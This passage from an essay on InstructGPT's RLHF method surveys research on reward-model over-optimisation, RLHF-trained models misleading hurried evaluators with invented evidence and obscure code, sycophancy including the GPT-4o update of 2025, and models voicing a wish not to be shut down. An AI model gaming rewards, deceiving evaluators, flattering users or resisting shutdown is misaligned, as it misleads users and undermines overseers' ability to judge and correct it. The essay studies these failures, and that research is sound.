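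Publication probably mattered more to developers further behind, such as Meta, Baidu and the open-source projects. Without the InstructGPT paper, they would have lacked OpenAI's evidence that RLHF worked on a wide range of customers' requests, along with its settings and its account of failed variants. They could still have started from Stiennon and colleagues' code and, from April 2022, Anthropic's description of a general assistant trained with RLHF. Even with the paper, Zheng and colleagues saw plain PPO fail repeatedly. The paper plausibly saved such a team some weeks or months of experiments, but that is a guess. The effect on the date of AGI would be much smaller, because leaders don't automatically move faster when a follower catches up sooner.

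Publication may have mattered most by helping companies behind the leaders build capable assistants, which would put more competitive pressure on the leaders. Habryka feared this effect alongside the lost weeks. Meta's Llama 2-Chat is the clearest candidate for such help, because its PPO settings closely resemble InstructGPT's. But Meta also had the money and staff to find workable settings by trial and error.

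How much the paper sped up AI development depended on OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT almost nine months later. Before the launch, most companies had no urgent reason to build what the paper described. Afterwards they did, and the paper saved them some of the work. Without ChatGPT, the paper might have sped up OpenAI's rivals very little until another company revealed the demand.

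## Where human approval and good behaviour come apart

The method that other developers copied from InstructGPT trains a model to give answers that people approve of. Those are usually also the better answers, but a labeler can approve of a false answer, and a reward model can give a high score to an answer that no labeler would like. PPO trains the model toward high scores in both cases, and too much optimisation can make even small errors in the scores matter.

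InstructGPT gave an evasive answer when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, probably because Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility. GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball would bounce off. A hedge is better than nonsense like that. If labelers often saw such pairs, their rankings would have taught the reward model to favour hedging without teaching it when hedging is unnecessary.

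Ouyang and colleagues proposed adversarial data collection as a remedy, in which labelers look for a model's worst answers and developers add them, with labels, to the training data. They believed this could dramatically reduce the hedging, but they reported no test.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model is trained too far to maximise a learned score. Schulman and Hilton had also worked on InstructGPT. Having people judge the model at every point in training would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth.

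This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of these proxies, either with PPO or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

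Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives a gold score of 0.8 at a distance of 1, a peak of 1.25 at 2.5, and 0.8 again at 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

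Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen models in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, truly 1 point above it. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore improves the true score by half as much, on average, but doesn't lower it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" only for the falling part of the curve, where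 a higher proxy score means a lower true one.

In this experiment the evaluator is right by definition, so the fault lies in the reward model and in how hard the training pushes against it. Several remedies had measurable effects:

- **Larger reward models** lowered $\beta$ smoothly.
- **More comparisons** also helped. Below about 2,000, reward models barely did better than chance. Four passes through the same data gave no improvement over one, while four times as much data gave a substantial one.
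- **A KL penalty** did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked much like stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help too. If developers split training into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a gain of $\beta d\log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions but did not test it.

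Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, such as DPO. GPT-4's judgments served as the truth in these tests. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

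Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out mistakes by labelers, who may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Their "gold" model was trained on the choices of such labelers, so some answers that counted as good in the experiment may not have been good.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's output before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write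 and run their own tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one based on users' general comparisons of chatbots on the site Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced the answers they judged.

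| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

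The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

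Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen's own model. Rewarding models for actual correctness worked better, and those models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll blame the experiment's software for much of this. It cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens during training, which left 86–88% of examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the main way left to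 earn a higher score was to write persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. In the one set-up they tested, which used the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but withheld the previously missing text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they examined the programming task only briefly, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

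*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that cutting off long texts is common in RLHF software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

Whichever side is right, people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The critics' results cast doubt on whether a carefully built RLHF system would produce such models. In the question-answering task, the main fault seems to be that the reward model couldn't check the answers it scored, and hurried evaluators then missed the resulting errors.

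### Sycophancy

Some false answers win approval because they agree with the user. Researchers call the tendency to give such answers sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

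To see whether human feedback rewards this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

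The researchers then studied the reward model behind Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. It scored a well-written sycophantic answer, which endorsed the misconception, above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections gave no explanation and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the corrections explained the error, the reward model usually scored them higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs, so persuasive writing rather than flattery must have convinced them.

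Sharma and colleagues also measured how much a better reward model would reduce sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and used a reward model to choose one answer from each set. With Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. With an ideal reward model that always preferred truthful answers, about 25% were, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. The 50-point difference is therefore due to flaws in Claude 2's reward model.

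No developer has an ideal reward model. As a practical substitute, the researchers placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. This reduced sycophancy somewhat, but much less than the ideal model did. They also suggest combining more people's judgments or helping labelers check answers.

More optimisation did not always produce more sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced how often the answers repeated a user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

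### Which stage makes a model sycophantic

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed up that last point by running three sycophancy tests on each of three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In one of the largest increases, Tülu 3 went from agreeing with users' opinions 84.8% of the time to 92.0%, but it abandoned correct answers under pressure less often, down from 50.9% to 45.1%.

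Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences, and recommend selecting data against sycophancy at every stage. They infer this from their measurements and do not claim to have tested it as a remedy. Their evidence about InstructGPT's method is also limited, because the models they studied learned preferences through DPO or a related technique, without PPO or a separate reward model. Demonstrations can also carry other people's preferences if developers copy them from an existing assistant, as Alpaca's developers did.

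Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer because the user objected, while every model with later training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues found high rates in base models on a similar test, but base models often start writing questions of their own, and Yang's team had to discard such replies, which makes the base-model figures harder to trust. Both teams found sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so changing only the reward model would leave part of the problem in place.

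### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference signals can still make a sycophantic model much worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

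OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it added that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes.

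If OpenAI was right, the problem began with the evaluators, who were now users rating the replies they received. A paid labeler comparing two replies to a stranger's angry message has less reason to choose the one that takes the stranger's side. OpenAI then combined its rewards in a way that gave users' approval more influence over the model.

OpenAI's usual tests of the model looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That trial could hardly have exposed the sycophancy, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and it later called that decision wrong.

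OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions before release, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user ratings looked good. It gave no figures for how sycophantic the withdrawn version was or how much the restored one improved on it.

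## Whether InstructGPT's method counts as alignment

Flattering and misleading answers are failures of RLHF, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". They claimed only to have made progress on alignment, and people who accept all their measurements still disagree about whether they did.

### The case for starting with current models

According to Ouyang and colleagues, alignment research before InstructGPT had mostly consisted of theory, experiments in small artificial settings and training on public language datasets. They chose to work on models that customers were using because this gives researchers clear feedback about which techniques work and forces them to keep pace with progress in machine learning. They acknowledge a disadvantage, which is that this approach doesn't address problems that appear only in systems more capable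 than people.

They also expected RLHF to be useful for supervising such systems later. Several proposals still train a model on expensive human judgments but give the judges more help. In recursive reward modelling, for instance, people evaluate a model's work with help from other models already trained on easier tasks. OpenAI's project on summarising novels was a step in this direction.

RLHF's low cost and small alignment tax also support the argument, because companies may skip a method that is expensive or makes their models less capable.

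The claim about generalisation is more ambitious. Nobody can supervise a model on every task it performs, so an alignment method has to affect behaviour on tasks with little feedback. InstructGPT followed some instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with careful prompting, so the tendency to treat a prompt as a request probably carried over, rather than any new skill in French or programming.

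Companies routinely fine-tune models on human data before selling them. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues say their project differs from this practice because its purpose was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models rather than to serve one company's use. Purpose can affect which experiments researchers run and publish, but a given training run has the same effect on a model whatever its purpose.

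Christiano defended RLHF but did not think that every improvement to it helped. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that "we should reject a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'". He wanted researchers to explain which important failure their work would address, and listed four kinds of work that he found especially promising:

- preventing failures that are too rare or too dangerous to correct through training on real cases
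- getting correct answers on subjects where people can't easily judge them
- fixing cases where a model evidently "knows" the answer, or what people want, but does something else
- creating small, safe examples of the failures that could be catastrophic in stronger systems

InstructGPT fits the third description best, since GPT-3 often failed to use abilities it had. The project did little for subjects that people can't easily judge, because labelers generally skipped them.

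### The case that it improved a product

A model that follows instructions better is more useful to customers, but it also follows harmful instructions better, as InstructGPT did when asked for advice on stealing from a grocery store. OpenAI's researchers allowed such outputs partly because harm depends on context. A developer might, for example, want toxic text to add to a dataset.

One commenter on Christiano's post argued that it is much easier to advance AI capabilities than alignment, especially for researchers who aren't working on alignment's "core problems". Christiano replied that this view of what counts as core was "totally unjustified". They disagreed about which problems belong to the field, and that disagreement can't be resolved using InstructGPT's win rates.

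Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe a related argument about "business alignment". According to this argument, researchers have reduced human values to preferences, and then preferences to what people want from business tasks such as summarising and copy-editing. Ren and colleagues list this among "dubious" intuitive arguments for and against alignment research, because they think only measurement can settle such disputes. Still, the argument describes fairly well what OpenAI's customers asked for.

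But a commercially valuable method can also be valuable for alignment. InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3, which made it a better product and also brought it closer to the honesty that Ouyang and colleagues wanted. The argument that the method was product work is more convincing as a warning against counting every gain in usefulness as a gain in safety.

### Whether RLHF covers up problems

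Some people in AI safety worry more that RLHF conceals problems. It discourages behaviour that looks bad to labelers, so it can leave behaviour that looks fine but isn't. Once the obvious symptoms are gone, the remaining problems may be harder to study, and companies may see less need to fix them properly.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and can also use it to create the problem they want to study by training a model with a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results. He argued that without RLHF, people would dismiss such problems until they had tried "a thousand other hacks". Wen and colleagues later took a similar approach, using RLHF to study how models mislead hurried evaluators.

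He also doubted that avoiding RLHF would force companies to look for deeper solutions. A company that ran into a problem RLHF could fix would adopt RLHF then, or use a cruder technique. He thought the objection relied on an unrealistically optimistic view of how people respond to superficial problems.

Christiano's reply is most convincing for researchers who can compare models trained in different ways. Customers usually see only the finished model, and its polite answers may lead them to trust it too much. The reply also leaves open whether developers will run the right tests, and OpenAI didn't run them before it released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

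Another commenter objected that RLHF may change a model's predictions in ways that are hard to foresee. A base model's predictions reflect text that people really wrote, which gives researchers some idea of what to expect. Training it to produce conversations that are more polite than real ones may also change its other predictions. The commenter called RLHF a "surface-level instrument" for changing something much more complicated, but said they had little confidence in the argument.

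Christiano answered that supervised fine-tuning causes almost all the same changes, and that nobody had explained how those changes would lead to catastrophe. He accepted one difference, which is that a model trained to earn reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it, while a model that imitates people won't deliberately do something none of them would do.

Participants also discussed Anthropic research in which models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down. One participant pointed out that the research found much the same behaviour in large base models. The finding is therefore weak evidence that RLHF itself produces a dangerous goal, although RLHF could still make such statements more common.

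### The superficial alignment hypothesis

It is easier to test how much fine-tuning adds to a model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining and that alignment then teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to align a model.

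Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all resembled those of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts:

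| LIMA's opponent | LIMA's answer as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The result against text-davinci-003 is the most relevant, because that model is the closest of the four to InstructGPT in method. But LIMA had a different base model, and the percentages include ties. The comparison shows that a strong base model fine-tuned on good demonstrations can compete with an RLHF product, but not what RLHF would have added to LIMA.

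LIMA's training data was also larger than the figure of 1,000 examples suggests. Average lengths imply that its answers contained about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 620,000 in OpenAI's much more numerous but shorter demonstrations. So many of those demonstrations were only a few words long that this may be part of the reason OpenAI's SFT baseline lost to InstructGPT.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT did not rate its replies as more helpful. By contrast, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in ten test dialogues from 45% to 76%. The base model evidently already had most of the ability it needed for conversation and needed only a few demonstrations of the format.

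Safety was harder to teach this way. The training set included 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA gave advice on sedating it. Zhou and colleagues also found that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer. A model can therefore learn an assistant's style from a few examples and still behave unreliably on difficult prompts.

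### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a more direct way to look for superficial changes. The tuned model, such as Llama 2-Chat, first writes an answer. At each position, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, and have it rank every possible next token by probability. They sort the tuned model's tokens into three groups by their rank in the base model's list. If most of the tokens are at or near the top, the base model would have made nearly the same choices given the same preceding text.

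This method measures how often fine-tuning changes a choice, but not how much each change matters. Suppose a tuned model answers a request for theft advice with a 100-token refusal. The base model might rank only the first token low, because the other 99 could be likely continuations once the refusal has begun. Only 1% of the tokens would have shifted, but without that shift the user might have received instructions for stealing.

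### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested whether LIMA's examples also bring out a model's ability to reason. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. The model trained on task examples did far better on school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. Teaching the model an assistant's style therefore didn't bring out everything it could do. But 1,000 examples are very few compared with the base model's training data, so the improvement is compatible with much of the ability already being there.

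Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measure of how much information a developer must add to a model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $T$ is a task and $\delta$ is the required score. $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches this score with access to the model. By this measure, the hypothesis holds if a short program is enough for many tasks that would require a very long one without the model.

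Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Each contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of extra parameters. The code of standard software libraries didn't count toward the length. The results are upper limits on the shortest length, because a shorter program might exist.

They tested three open models on mathematics, translation and instruction following. On school mathematics, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about 90 words of uncompressed English) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching the highest scores on instruction following took a little over a megabyte, far less than the terabytes of text used to train the base models.

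The comparison with models that had received further training is less favourable to the hypothesis. The best program for the SmolLM3 base model reached 58.4% in mathematics, and performance levelled off only when programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers trained the model further, it could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training made existing abilities much easier to reach. But the higher score could also mean the model learned something new. The developers included training data for both the mathematics and instruction-following tests, which may explain part of the effect.

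In 2025, Chen and colleagues argued that reasoning is more than superficial because training only a model's last layer didn't produce good reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the last layer produced neither short programs nor high scores, so its failure is weak evidence about whether other small changes would work. They also disagreed with critics who expected a few examples to bring a model to its maximum performance. Their version of the hypothesis allows the last few points to require much more information, and sets no program length at which a change stops being superficial.

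This research supports OpenAI's claim that InstructGPT "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It also weakens the argument that RLHF is just capabilities research, since most of the ability came from the base model. But it makes InstructGPT look less impressive as a solution to alignment, because bringing out an ability is different from controlling how a model uses it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested how well models did mathematics, translated and followed checkable instructions, not whether they were honest or resisted misuse. They say models are "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to it, to avoid confusion with AI safety.

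### Whether safety scores track general capability

Ren and colleagues proposed a way to test research that claims to improve safety. If more capable models automatically score better on a safety benchmark, a company can present gains in capability as gains in safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They combined twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and language into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, which captured about 71% of the variation across the tests. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

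A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. The table compares their results with the most similar findings on InstructGPT.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Nearest finding on InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversations rated by AI judges | 78.7% | Labelers strongly preferred it to GPT-3 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | 62.1% | The same |
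| TruthfulQA | 81.2% | A small improvement, except in the smallest model |
| Winogender | 75.6% | No improvement in bias |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | No improvement in bias |

This seems to count against InstructGPT. Its clearest gains were in human preference and truthfulness, which usually rise with capability, and it made no progress on CrowS-Pairs, which is largely independent of capability. But the tests Ren and colleagues used only approximately match OpenAI's. For example, their version of TruthfulQA was multiple-choice, while OpenAI's main results came from answers the models wrote.

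A correlation across different models also can't explain a change within one model. OpenAI compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned versions of the same size and architecture, so the gains can't have come from a larger base model. Ren and colleagues recognise that holding the model constant can separate safety from capability, but warn that researchers tend to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular.

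InstructGPT's own results show that general capability can't have been the main reason labelers preferred its answers. Plain PPO lowered the largest model's score on HellaSwag, one of Ren's twelve capability tests, yet labelers liked that model's answers much more than GPT-3's. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, although the smaller model scored far lower on HellaSwag. These results don't show that the models became safer, since a model can become more obedient without becoming more capable or less harmful.

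Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist as models improve. Instruction following may not have been one, because they found that some of the best base models outperformed many chat models on MT-Bench. However, newer base models may have had an advantage over GPT-3, since their training text could include conversations with chatbots. Sycophancy is a better candidate because it was worse in more capable models, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and avoiding sycophancy, but OpenAI did not measure it for InstructGPT.

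### Facts and definitions

Whether InstructGPT's answer about stealing from a grocery store was aligned depends on the definition of alignment. If alignment means doing what the user intends, the answer was a success. If it means avoiding harm even when the user asks for it, GPT-3's useless reply was better. Ouyang and colleagues included both helpfulness and harmlessness in their definition, so the answer meets the first criterion but violates the second. Ren and colleagues define safety research by goals that are measurably separate from general capability, and people who use that definition will give OpenAI less credit for pleasing its customers. More data on how often InstructGPT follows instructions can't show which definition is right.

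Whether lessons from current models will apply to stronger ones is an empirical question. Christiano thought researchers could learn a great deal by training weak AI systems against weak overseers, to see whether the systems behave well only until they can get away with misbehaving. He expected stronger systems to be similar in many ways, because developers would probably train them in much the same way. A critic replied that the lessons would carry over only if the weak and strong systems got their capabilities from similar sources, and that looking for such systems could itself advance AI. Researchers could test part of this by finding a remedy that works in weak models and checking whether it still works as the models improve. InstructGPT made this kind of experiment easier to run, but did not include one.

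The concern about hidden problems can be partly tested. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge how much easier a released model makes a dangerous task. Researchers could apply it before and after safety training. If a few hundred bytes were still enough to restore the harmful behaviour, the training would have made it less visible but not much harder to reach.
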